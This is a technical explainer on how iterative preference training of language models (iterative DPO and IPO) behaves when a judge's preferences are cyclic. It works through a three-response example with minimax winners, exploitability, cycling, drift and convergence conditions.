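# Cycling and convergence when a language model is trained to beat its own latest version

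## The preference game and a three-response example

Preference training uses comparisons between a language model's responses to steer what it writes. It comes after pretraining and, usually, some training on example answers. The simplest version uses a single batch of comparisons. Many methods instead run in rounds, and in each round the model trains to beat the version of itself from the previous round. If the judge comparing the responses ranks them consistently, there is a best response for the model to converge to. But if the judge prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, it is much less obvious what the model will converge to, or whether it will converge at all.

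A round begins with a prompt, such as a user's question. The current model generates several responses by random sampling, so they usually differ. A judge, either a person or another model, picks the better response in each pair. Training then makes the winning responses more probable and the losing ones less probable, and the updated model writes the responses for the next round. In the experiments in *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024), a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote five responses to each of about 10,000 prompts per round. A judge model compared every pair among the five, and the best and worst responses became a training pair. The loop ran for up to 42 rounds.

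A policy is the probability distribution over responses that a model produces for a prompt. The theory mostly treats one prompt at a time, as if changing the model's answers to one prompt didn't affect its answers to others. Real networks share parameters across prompts, so this is an idealization, but it makes the training loop simple enough to work through by hand.

### Preferences that run in a circle

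Suppose there are only three possible responses, A, B and C. Liu and colleagues use a judge who prefers B to A with probability 0.9, C to B with probability 0.9, and A to C with probability 0.8. In the preference matrix P, the entry for responses i and j is the probability that the judge prefers i to j. This is 0.5 when i and j are the same response.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
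| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Preferences like these are intransitive because B beats A and C beats B, yet C loses to A. A population of judges can produce such a cycle even if no individual judge is inconsistent. If a third of the judges rank the responses C, B, A from best to worst, another third B, A, C, and the rest A, C, B, then two thirds prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same two-thirds cycle with three types of people, each with a firm view about one pair of responses and no view about the other two.

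Judges who each rank the three responses consistently could not produce these probabilities. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so the probabilities would sum to at most 2, but here they sum to 2.6. Some individual judges must therefore have inconsistent preferences, and the example is better read as a stress test for training methods than as a picture of a typical group of raters.

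The win rate of one policy over another is the probability that the judge prefers a response drawn from the first to a response drawn from the second. For policies π and μ,

P(π ≻ μ) = Σᵢⱼ π(i) Pᵢⱼ μ(j).

The example starts from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), meaning 20% A, 50% B and 30% C. Against it, C scores 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.39 for A and 0.46 for B. So C is the best reply to the starting policy, mostly because B is common there and C usually beats B.

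A policy's exploitability measures how far it is from safety, and equals one half minus its lowest win rate against any opponent. To find that lowest rate, it is enough to check opponents that always give the same response, because the win rate against a mixture is an average of the win rates against the responses in it. The starting policy does worst against a model that always answers C, with a win rate of 0.36, so its exploitability is 0.14. Many papers, including *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instead report the duality gap, which is exactly twice the exploitability when the game has no penalty terms.

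### Why some policy always wins at least half the time

Comparing two policies is a game in which each player submits a policy and receives its win rate over the other's. The two payoffs always sum to one because Pᵢⱼ + Pⱼᵢ = 1. The game is also symmetric because both players choose from the same responses and face the same judge, so swapping the players only swaps the payoffs.

If the players could choose only single responses, moving second would be a large advantage. A player who had to announce one response first would do best with C, the other would reply with A, and the first player would win 0.2 of the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that this advantage disappears once players may mix:

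max over π of min over μ of P(π ≻ μ) = min over μ of max over π of P(π ≻ μ).

On the left, the first player commits to a mixture and the opponent replies; on the right, the opponent commits first. Both sides equal the same value, v. The first player can guarantee v, and the second can guarantee 1 − v because the payoffs sum to one. By symmetry, both players can guarantee the same amount, so v is one half. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every other policy. That policy is the minimax winner, and its exploitability is zero. The argument requires a finite set of responses, which any cap on length provides, but it doesn't require the judge to be consistent.

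Finding it in the example takes a few lines. Write the policy as (a, b, c). No response may score above one half against it. The three scores, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, average to exactly one half, because a policy ties with itself. So every response in use must score exactly one half. All three must be in use: leave one out and the stronger of the remaining pair beats the mixture, and any single response on its own loses to something. Subtracting one half from each score gives

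- for A: −0.4b + 0.3c = 0
- for B: 0.4a − 0.4c = 0
- for C: −0.3a + 0.4b = 0

Hence a = c and b = ¾a, and since the shares sum to one, the minimax winner is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Each response's share is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. B gets the smallest share because the contest between A and C has the smallest margin.

| Opponent (A, B, C) | A scores | B scores | C scores | Opponent's exploitability |
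|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| always B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| always C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| start (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| equal thirds | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The guarantee is defensive. Against a model that always answers A, the minimax winner wins only half the time. Always answering B would have a win rate of 0.9 against that model, but only 0.1 against one that always answers C.

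*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea through voting theory back to Kreweras in 1965. In voting theory, the responses are candidates and the policy is a lottery that picks the winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that choosing these "maximal lotteries" is the only lottery rule that meets two demands at once: if two electorates agree on a lottery, merging them must leave it unchanged, and adding near-copies of one candidate must not affect the chances of the others. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to electorates with a finite number of voters. If one candidate beats all the rest, the maximal lottery picks that candidate with certainty, and it mixes only if there is no such candidate. It is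 almost always unique, and linear programming finds it efficiently.

Machine learning researchers studied the same object in dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Earlier work had mostly assumed that some option beats all others. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption and named the mixed solution the von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues call it the Nash equilibrium of the preference model, which is why "Nash policy" is common in work on language models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) includes a small demonstration in which a language model was trained on cyclic preferences over three colours, using a method based on maximal lotteries. The trained model named each colour about 33% of the time.

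### One score per response

Much preference training assumes that no cycles exist. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response i a single score r(i) and sets

P(i ≻ j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Under this model, odds multiply along a chain. If B beats A at odds of 9 to 1 and C beats B at 9 to 1, then C must beat A at 81 to 1. That is a probability of about 0.99, but the judge in the example gives 0.2.

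Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the choice of opponent hardly matters. Raising a response's score raises its win rate against every other response, so the highest-scoring response is the best reply to any opponent. A new opponent changes the win rates but not their order. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that averaging the log-odds r(i) − r(j) over the opponent's responses j gives r(i) minus a constant, so a new opponent shifts every response's average log-odds by the same amount. In the cyclic example, the best reply does depend on the opponent. It is B if the opponent always answers A, C if the opponent always answers B, and A if the opponent always answers C.

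A method can still fit Bradley–Terry scores to a cyclic judge. A theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data and if each response's score can be set independently, the fit ranks responses by their win rate against the policy that supplied the comparisons. Voting theorists call this win rate the Borda score.

With pairs sampled from the starting policy, the fitted scores are about −0.30 for A, 0 for B and 0.77 for C. These scores imply that C beats A 74% of the time, but the actual rate is 20%. If the pairs are sampled from a policy that answers C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the win rates are 0.70 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.51 for C. A moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, even though the judge is the same. The ranking can therefore change from round to round in a loop that draws its comparisons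 from its own latest policy.

The Borda ranking also depends on how many paraphrases of each response are in the pool. When A, B and C are sampled equally often, C has the highest Borda score. Adding one paraphrase of C, tied with the original, puts A ahead of C, 0.55 to 0.525. The minimax winner still gives A probability 4/11 and B 3/11, and the two versions of C share the remaining 4/11.

### What DPO and IPO fit

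Preference training usually limits how far the new policy may move from a reference policy, written π_ref. The limit takes the form of a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. From the starting policy, moving to the minimax winner costs 0.12, and moving to always answering C costs 1.20. If an update maximizes an average score minus 1/η times this divergence, the exact solution is

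π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(η · score(y)).

The number η is the step size. A large η means a weak penalty and a long move.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate step of training a reward model. For pairs with a winner w and a loser l, it minimizes

L_DPO = −E log σ( (1/η) · ( log π(w)/π_ref(w) − log π(l)/π_ref(l) ) ).

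DPO fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with (1/η) log π(y)/π_ref(y) as the score of y. When the judge's preferences are cyclic, it therefore ranks responses by their win rates against the policy that generated the pairs.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic curve with a squared error:

L_IPO = E ( log π(w)/π_ref(w) − log π(l)/π_ref(l) − η/2 )².

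Every comparison has the same target, a gap of η/2 in the winner's favour. What the loss fits becomes clear on averaging. B beats A nine times in ten, so the target for B over A is +η/2 nine times and −η/2 once, or 0.4η on average. Likewise the target is 0.4η for C over B and 0.3η for A over C. No set of one number per response can meet all three, because the gaps around a circle must sum to zero. The least-squares compromise gives each response η times its win rate against the policy μ that generated the pairs, up to a constant, so the minimizer is

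π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(η · P(y ≻ μ)).

When the starting policy is used as both μ and π_ref, a step size of 1 moves the model to about (0.18, 0.48, 0.34), and a step size of 10 moves it to about (0.04, 0.21, 0.75). In both cases, C's probability rises relative to A's, even though the judge prefers A to C four times out of five.

The two losses differ most when a preference is certain. If one of two responses always wins, its Bradley–Terry score must grow without bound, and DPO drives the other response's probability to zero whatever the penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to avoid this. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so one exact IPO update changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^η.

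### The opponent and the reference policy

The IPO solution contains two older policies. The opponent μ supplies the responses that the trained policy competes with, and so determines every score. The reference policy π_ref sets the point from which the update moves. The two are easy to confuse because the standard DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues samples its pairs from the reference policy, so one model fills both roles. When training runs in rounds, whoever trains the model has to decide which of the two to refresh, meaning replace with the latest policy.

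If the opponent and the reference both stay at the starting policy, every round of exact IPO returns the same policy as the first. If only the reference is refreshed, the scores stay at 0.39, 0.46 and 0.64, so each round multiplies the odds of C against B by e^(0.18η) and the model drifts towards always answering C. The loop doesn't cycle in this case, but its exploitability worsens from 0.14 at the start to 0.30 at the end.

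When only the opponent is updated, the scores depend on the model's current behavior, while the starting policy keeps pulling the model back. Nash-MD, Online IPO and INPO, which keep a fixed reference policy, are designed to find the equilibrium of this regularized game, in which each player also incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the reference. That equilibrium generally differs from the minimax winner.

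Refreshing both the opponent and the reference after every round gives the multiplicative weights update, which multiplies each response's current probability by the exponential of η times its win rate against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) all three win rates are equal, so the update changes nothing. This does not establish whether a model that starts elsewhere ever reaches that point. How often each is refreshed also matters, since a method can refresh the opponent at every update and the reference only rarely.

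### The last round and the average of all rounds

The result of a training loop can mean either the last iterate or the average iterate. The last iterate is the policy from the final round, which a developer would normally deploy. The average iterate is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, so each response comes from the model of a randomly chosen round.

The last iterate can be much more exploitable than the average. If a model always answers A in one round, B in the next and C in the third, and then repeats the cycle, its last iterate has an exploitability of 0.30 or 0.40, whenever training stops. Its average over complete cycles gives each response one third of the time and has an exploitability of 0.03. A theorem about the average over all rounds, such as those for SPO and SPPO, can therefore hold even when the final model is easy to beat.

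Liu and colleagues point out that deploying the average means serving the models from all rounds at once, and they know of nobody who has done it. Averaging their parameters into one network would leave only one model to serve, but the result is generally a different policy, and the theorems about the mixture do not apply to it.

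## Iterative DPO and jumping to the best reply

The simplest way to run DPO in rounds is to train the model, collect new comparisons of what it now writes, and train again. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, proposed this under the name Iterative DPO. Their version of the loop went as follows:

1. Start from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers, and run DPO on 10,000 human comparisons.
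2. Have the resulting model write four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts.
3. Score every response with a reward model, pair the best of the four with the worst, and discard the other two.
4. Run DPO again on the old and new pairs together.

The first DPO model won 50.2% of comparisons against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with language models as judges. The second won 53.6%. The gain provides little evidence about cycling, because the loop regenerated its data only once. The judge in step 3 also gave each response a single number, which rules out cycles.

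The idea spread quickly. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) lists eleven works from 2023 and 2024 on online iterative DPO, most of which alternate between training and collecting new labels. Their loops vary. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), each round starts from the latest model, and the loss has an extra term that raises the probability of the winning response.

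The reference policy varies too. *AIPO* (2024) updates it every round, and so does *SAEExplainer* (2026), which uses two rounds of DPO to train a model that explains features inside neural networks. *LegalDrill* (2026) describes iterative DPO with a fixed reference. All of these versions update the opponent, because the latest model generates the new pairs.

### Why one round can go all the way

DPO fits a Bradley–Terry score θ to each response. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive the condition that these scores satisfy when the pairs come from a policy μ and the fit is exact. For every response i,

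Σⱼ μ(j) Pᵢⱼ = Σⱼ μ(j) σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

The left side is the response's real win rate against μ, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. The best reply to μ, which in this loop is the previous round's model, therefore gets the highest score. The KL coefficient, 1/η, determines how far the policy moves towards that reply. If the coefficient is small enough, the scores outweigh the reference policy and nearly all the probability goes to the best reply.

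In the example, the starting policy answers C 30% of the time. One exact DPO round raises this to 36% with a KL coefficient of 3.3, to 50% with a coefficient of 1, and to 99.9% with a coefficient of 0.1. When Liu and colleagues tuned ordinary DPO on a real language model, they got the best results with a coefficient of 0.01.

A larger coefficient helps less when preferences are nearly certain. With only two responses, an exact round multiplies the odds of the better one by (p/(1 − p))^η, where p is its probability of winning. With a coefficient of 1, this factor is 9 for p = 0.9 and about 10,000 for p = 0.9999.

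Preferences can also look certain when they aren't. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a response that wins 80% of the time may win every comparison in a small sample. With three comparisons, this happens about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With one label per pair, as is common in language-model training, every preference looks certain. The model may then jump to the wrong response, because the weaker one wins one comparison in five.

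Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that older methods with a separate reward model suffer less from this, because the reward model never fits the infinite scores that completely certain preferences would require. DPO lacks this protection, though stopping training early can have a similar effect. A real DPO round therefore usually falls short of the exact solution, and "jumping to the best reply" describes the limiting case in which the penalty is very weak and training is complete.

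### Following the jumps

Suppose each round does go all the way. The model then jumps to C and from there goes round the cycle.

| Round | Policy | Win rate over the previous policy | Win rate over the policy two rounds back | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | – | – | 0.14 |
| 1 | always C | 0.64 | – | 0.30 |
| 2 | always A | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 3 | always B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
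| 4 | always C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | always A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see win rates of 80% or 90% in every round after the first. The models from rounds 1 and 4 are the same policy, but under the Bradley–Terry model those win rates would make the round 4 model a 324 to 1 favourite over the round 1 model. Every policy in the cycle is also more exploitable than the one the developer started with. Testing each model against the one from two rounds back would reveal the problem from round 3 on, with win rates of 10% or 20%.

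Averaging the rounds helps, but it gives the equal mixture, which C still beats 53% of the time. The error can be larger, because a best reply depends on which response wins most often, not by how much. If A beat C 55% of the time instead of 80%, the jumps would follow the same cycle and still average to the equal mixture. But the minimax winner would move to about (0.47, 0.06, 0.47), and C would beat the equal mixture 62% of the time.

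Exact DPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a fixed reference reproduces this cycle, with at least 99.9% of the probability on the table's response in each round. Refreshing the reference as well keeps the order the same but slows the cycle. The model goes to C, spends two rounds on A and two on B, and then stays on C for five. Each update now multiplies the latest probabilities, so a response whose probability has fallen close to zero needs several rounds to recover.

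These calculations assume that the judge sees every pair, however rare. A real loop trains only on responses that the model writes. After the first jump, five samples from the model have about a 0.4% chance of including anything other than C. If all five are C, the judge has nothing to compare, and the loop gets no evidence that A would win. A real model could therefore get stuck on C instead of cycling. Its exploitability would be 0.30 in either case.

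### The loop in simulation

Liu and colleagues ran iterative DPO on this same three-response example, from the same starting policy, with enough sampled comparisons per round to make sampling noise unimportant. The policy cycled between extremes without ever settling, at times giving A with probability close to 1.

They tentatively suggest an explanation similar to the pattern in the table above: each round of DPO ends at a nearly deterministic policy, the new comparisons favour a different response, and the next round moves there. Their own settings make this unlikely, because at η = 0.3, a KL coefficient of about 3.3, an exact first round moves C only from 30% to 36%. The extremes must have built up over many rounds, which requires the reference to move along with the model.

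The analysis by Chen and colleagues fits this slower route better. They study a general loop in which two settings control the refreshing. α sets how far the reference follows the latest policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a fully refreshed one. λ is the share of sampled responses that comes from the latest policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. Their test case is a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next with the same probability, ½ + a, and the fixed policies produce all three equally often.

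The equal mixture is then a resting point. If the policy starts slightly away from it, each round rotates the deviation around the resting point and multiplies its size by about

√(α² + (16/3) a² η² λ²).

If this factor is above 1, the policy spirals outward and keeps oscillating. When the reference is fully refreshed, α is 1. If some of the pairs also come from the latest policy, the factor exceeds 1 for every step size, so smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it.

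The same calculation works for the uneven A, B, C example, whose resting point is the minimax winner. With η = 0.3 and full refreshing, the deviation grows by about 3% per round, so it more than doubles in the roughly 26 rounds it takes to circle the minimax winner once. A model that starts near the minimax winner therefore drifts away from it without a large jump.

A fixed reference can stop the spiral, but only if the penalty is strong. In an even cycle where each response beats the next 90% of the time, with all pairs drawn from the latest policy, the KL coefficient must be above about 0.92. With a coefficient of 0.01, which worked best for Liu and colleagues' language model, a cycle of 50.5% preferences would be enough to make the resting point unstable. The 50.5% figure applies when every round reaches the exact DPO solution, so it overstates the risk of instability in a short training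 run.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the loop converges for any preference matrix if the updates are gentle enough. Their condition is very strict, requiring a KL coefficient of at least 72 with three responses, a fixed reference, and half of the samples drawn from a uniform source. The loop can also converge when the condition isn't met. In their simulations on a cyclic matrix of four responses built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset, DPO converged at low values of α, η and λ and began to oscillate as they raised any of the three.

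### What self-play takes for granted

Game-playing programs learned chess and Go by training against their own latest versions, a method called self-play that is older than language models. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) identify the assumption behind self-play, which is that a player that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This holds if every player has a rating and the higher-rated player is always favoured. In the table it fails by round 3, when B beats A 90% of the time but loses to the C of round 1 90% of the time.

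Refreshing the opponent helps even when ratings exist and the best reply is therefore the same against every opponent. A player far stronger than its opponent wins nearly every game, so further improvement barely changes the result and the player has almost nothing to learn from. A new opponent of similar strength restores the signal, which is a good reason to run preference training in rounds.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this kind splits into a part that ratings explain and a part that is purely cyclic, and most games have some of both. In the example, with the three responses weighted equally, the ratings are about −0.03 for A, 0 for B and 0.03 for C. Differences between these ratings account for at most 0.07 of any margin over one half. The rest is a cycle in which every link has a margin of 0.37, so self-play has very little room to raise the rating.

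Defenders of the simple loop can answer that many prompts have one response that beats all others. A model that reaches this response stays there, since any other reply would lose. If the whole ranking is consistent, the model is also sure to reach it. The best reply to any lower response must beat that response, so it ranks higher, and each round moves the model up until it reaches the top. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO itself with a fully refreshed reference, but they require a stronger form of consistency, in which preferences grow with distance in the ranking. The model then converges to giving the top response every time and so loses all variety.

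When responses have no consistent ranking, the loop may never find one that beats all the others. If we add a fourth response, D, that beats each of A, B and C 51% of the time, always answering D becomes the minimax winner. But the best reply to C is still A, which beats C 80% of the time, while D does so only 51% of the time. The best replies to A and B don't change either, so the loop cycles through A, B and C forever and never tries D. It would reach D only if D beat C more than 80% of the time, or A or B more than 90%. Fictitious play, an older method that replies to the average of all earlier policies, does find D, because D's 51% is the best score available against a balanced mixture of the other three.

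## Iterative IPO and when its updates settle

An exact DPO round can move nearly all of the probability to one response. An exact IPO round changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^η, so a small η keeps the policy's steps small. Even with small steps, the policy can still miss the minimax winner if the opponent and the reference both follow the latest policy. In the three-response example, the policy circles the minimax winner and ends each round a little further away. The loop can settle if one response beats all the others, or if part of the loop stays tied to an older policy.

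### One exact round is one multiplicative weights update

An exact IPO round multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by the exponential of η times its win rate against the opponent μ, then rescales. Now refresh both policies, so that μ and π_ref are both the latest policy π_t. Write mᵢ for the margin of response i, meaning its win rate against π_t minus one half. The new policy is

π_{t+1}(i) = π_t(i) exp(η mᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ π_t(j) exp(η mⱼ).

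This is the multiplicative weights update. Liu and colleagues describe it as a step of mirror descent, a general optimization method that follows the gradient while penalizing movement away from the current point.

Iterative IPO is equivalent to mirror descent only when the minimization is exact, the model can set each response's probability independently, and the pairs are independent samples from the latest policy. Liu and colleagues' language-model experiments don't meet the last condition because they keep only the best and worst of five responses. Their three-response simulation had enough samples to meet all three conditions, and iterative IPO behaved like mirror descent in it and cycled.

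Small steps are also an idealization. When Liu and colleagues tuned a single round of IPO on a real model, KL coefficients between 0.002 and 0.01 worked best, corresponding to η between 100 and 500. At η = 100, an exact round from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) would multiply the odds of C against B by e¹⁸, or about 66 million. The limit of e^η is too large to keep the step small at that setting. If a real round moves the model only a little, it is because training stops well short of the minimum.

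### Why every round ends further away

A natural measure of distance is the KL divergence from the minimax winner π* to the current policy, Σ π*(i) log(π*(i)/π_t(i)). One update changes it by

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z − η Σᵢ π*(i) mᵢ.

The sum on the right is the minimax winner's win rate over π_t, minus one half. If the minimax winner gives every response positive probability, as it does in the example, each response has a win rate of one half against it. Every policy then ties with it, so the sum is zero and the distance changes by log Z.

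By Jensen's inequality, an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The average margin Σ π_t(i) mᵢ is zero because a policy ties with itself, so Z is at least e⁰ = 1 and log Z is at least zero. It equals zero only if all the margins are equal, which happens only at a minimax winner. From any other policy, the distance grows whatever the step size.

At the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the margins are −0.11 for A, −0.04 for B and 0.14 for C. With a step size of 1,

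Z = 0.2e^(−0.11) + 0.5e^(−0.04) + 0.3e^(0.14) ≈ 1.0046.

The new policy is about (0.178, 0.478, 0.343), and its KL distance from the minimax winner has grown from 0.1220 to 0.1267. But the new policy beats the old one 50.9% of the time, and its exploitability is slightly lower, at 0.138 instead of 0.140. Exploitability can rise and fall as the policy circles, so a small improvement over one round is weak evidence of where the loop is heading.

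For small steps, log Z is close to η²/2 times the variance of the margins. Halving the step size therefore cuts the drift per round to a quarter, but the policy needs about twice as many rounds to travel the same distance, so the drift over a full circuit only halves. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proves upper and lower bounds on the growth in terms of a closely related variance.

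### Closed orbits and the drift outward

If the step size shrinks towards zero while the number of rounds grows to match, the update becomes a smooth motion:

dπ(i)/dt = π(i) mᵢ.

Biologists use this equation, called the replicator dynamics, to model how competing types spread through a population. The KL distance now changes at the rate −Σ π*(i) mᵢ, which is zero. In the example, a⁴b³c⁴ therefore stays constant, where a, b and c are the probabilities of A, B and C. Policies with the same value of a⁴b³c⁴ form a closed loop around the minimax winner, and the policy moves around that loop forever. Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the probabilities of A and C each swing between 16% and 61%, and that of B between 10% and 52%.

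*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version for two learners playing a zero-sum game against each other. If the game has an equilibrium that gives every option some probability, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result covers a broad family of learning rules, and the two players can use different ones. With more than three responses, the path need not be a simple closed loop.

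In self-play, both players start from the same policy and so stay identical. Such starts are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible pairs, so a theorem about "almost every" trajectory does not necessarily cover them. For three responses, the constant KL distance shows that self-play also cycles, because it confines the policy to a loop.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also prove that each learner's average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/t along these trajectories. A loop can therefore have almost no regret and still never settle. However, low regret implies that the average over all rounds approaches equilibrium, and the guarantees for SPO and SPPO rely on this.

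In discrete rounds, the loops don't close, because each round adds log Z to the distance. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that the players move away from an equilibrium that uses every option and towards the boundary, where at least one option's probability approaches zero. This also holds if the players use different step sizes or reduce them over time. Smaller steps can slow the drift but can't reverse it, since log Z is never negative.

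Cheung independently proved by contradiction that the policy drifts to the boundary for constant step sizes. Suppose the KL distance stayed below some ceiling forever. The policy would then stay in a region that excludes both the boundary and a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Each round in that region adds at least a fixed positive amount to the distance, so the distance would pass the ceiling after finitely many rounds.

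In the example, at a step size of 1, a policy close to the minimax winner takes about 30 rounds to circle it, and its deviation nearly doubles in that time. At a step size of 0.1, a circuit takes about 300 rounds and the deviation grows by about 7%. The next table uses a step size of 10 so that the whole process is visible within a few rounds.

| Round | A | B | C | KL from the minimax winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
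| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 4% | 21% | 75% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.7% | 89% | 1.14 |
| 3 | 68% | 0.01% | 32% | 1.88 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.03% | 2% | 2.48 |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 0.1% | 2.54 |
| 6 | 57% | 43% | 0.004% | 3.03 |
| 7 | 2% | 98% | 0.0009% | 4.50 |
| 8 | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.04% | 4.57 |

The options take the lead in the same order as under best-reply jumps, but each one leads for longer than the last. A has more than 90% of the probability for two rounds, B for three, and C for six, from round 11 to round 16. Cheung proves that these swings never end in a two-player game whose only equilibrium uses every option, if the step size is constant and small enough. At least two of the probabilities keep falling below any threshold, however low, and then climbing back above a fixed level.

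Recovery depends on exact updates. At round 11, the probability of A is about one in 50 million, but the exact update still brings it back because A beats C. A loop that trains on sampled responses would get stuck on C.

### When one response beats all the others

The drift argument applies only if some minimax winner gives every response positive probability. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if the equilibria leave some responses out, the continuous-time policy drops those responses and keeps moving among the rest, unless the game's only equilibrium always gives the same response. Bailey and Piliouras prove that the discrete update also converges to the smallest set of responses that contains every equilibrium.

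This gives iterative IPO an advantage over best-reply jumps when response D is added again. D beats each of A, B and C 51% of the time, but the jumping loop never reaches it. Under the continuous-time update, the odds of D against the other three together grow by a factor of e^(0.01t), no matter how A, B and C share the remaining probability. The shares of A, B and C rise and fall in turn, while D's share rises steadily. D's growth is slow because its margin is only one percentage point. At a step size of 0.1, D needs roughly 10,000 rounds to go from 1% to 99%.

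D would not win if the opponent stayed fixed. C scores 0.64 and D scores 0.51 against the starting policy with a trace of D added, so IPO ranks C above D. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed source of pairs, there is some preference matrix for which IPO boosts another response more than the one that beats all the rest.

They also prove that a suitable source always exists if it can depend on the matrix. Here, a source that produces D almost every time works, because D scores 0.50 against itself and every other response scores 0.49 against D. A loop that samples from its own latest policy has such a source once D has become common.

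### Refreshing by degrees

Real training loops often refresh only part of the way. They may mix new responses with old data, or let the reference trail behind the model. Chen and colleagues analyse this with the same α (for the reference) and λ (for the samples) as in their DPO loop. They write β for the step size η. Each round of exact IPO then gives

log π_{t+1} = α log π_t + (1 − α) log π_ref + η P μ_t + constant,

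where μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀. Here π_ref is now a fixed base policy, and π₀ is a fixed source of responses. Setting α = λ = 1 recovers the multiplicative weights update.

Their test case is again the even cycle with margin a, with π_ref and π₀ both uniform. To see whether the uniform policy is a stable fixed point, we start a small distance from it and follow the deviation δ, three numbers that sum to zero, through one round.

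1. All three probabilities are close to 1/3, so their logarithms change by about 3δ. The reference carries a share α of this into the new policy, which contributes 3αδ.
2. The opponent differs from uniform by λδ, so the win rates change by λAδ, where A is the matrix of margins P − ½. The update multiplies this by η.
3. Turning log-probabilities back into probabilities divides the total by 3.

The new deviation is therefore

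δ_{t+1} = (α + (ηλ/3) A) δ_t.

Applying A twice multiplies any such deviation by −3a². A single application is thus a quarter-turn combined with a stretch by √3·a, and its eigenvalues are ±i√3·a. The eigenvalues of the whole round are α ± iηλa/√3, and the square of their size is α² + a²η²λ²/3. The uniform policy is unstable if

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1.

The policy then spirals outward, as it does under DPO, and with full refreshing this again happens at every step size.

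The matching expression for DPO has 16/3 in place of 1/3, so DPO becomes unstable at a quarter of the step size at which IPO does. The difference arises because the logistic curve has a slope of ¼ at zero. To reproduce a small margin in win rate, Bradley–Terry scores must differ by four times that margin, so a DPO round near the resting point moves four times as far as an IPO round with the same η.

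### The gap between the two conditions

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any start, for any preference matrix:

α + (ηλ/2)‖A‖ < 1,

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the margin matrix can stretch a vector. Under this condition, a round brings any two policies closer together, measured by their log-probabilities, by at least a fixed proportion. Repeated rounds must then lead to a single resting point.

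For the even cycle, ‖A‖ is √3·a. The table compares the two conditions when each response beats the next 90% of the time and all pairs come from the latest policy.

| Share of the reference refreshed (α) | Convergence guaranteed for η below | Uniform policy unstable for η above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.89 | 4.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 1 | no step size | every step size |

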